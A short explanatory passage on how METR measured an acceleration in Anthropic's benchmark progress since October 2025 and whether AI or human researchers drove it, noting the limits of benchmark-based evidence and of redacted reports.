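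The fastest sustained rate is higher than the average, so using it as the baseline lowers the ratio. On the public index, Anthropic's fastest year before October 2025 ran from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when its best score rose by 15.5 points. Measured against that year, the rate up to Fable 5.2 is about 1.6 times as high, rather than 1.9. The lower ratio doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy concerns capabilities in general, while ECI covers only benchmarks. But METR's interval includes ratios on both sides of 2, and a stricter baseline makes it less likely that benchmark scores alone would show a crossing.

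The slope ratio also cannot identify what caused the acceleration. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human researchers, based on interviews with the people involved. Its staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, partly because research also needs compute. In November, METR guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

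These positions concern different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but outsiders cannot check either of them. Anthropic withheld the details of the research advances behind Mythos Preview because it considered them too sensitive to publish. METR says that much of the evidence redacted from its own report was open to several interpretations. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused most of the gain.
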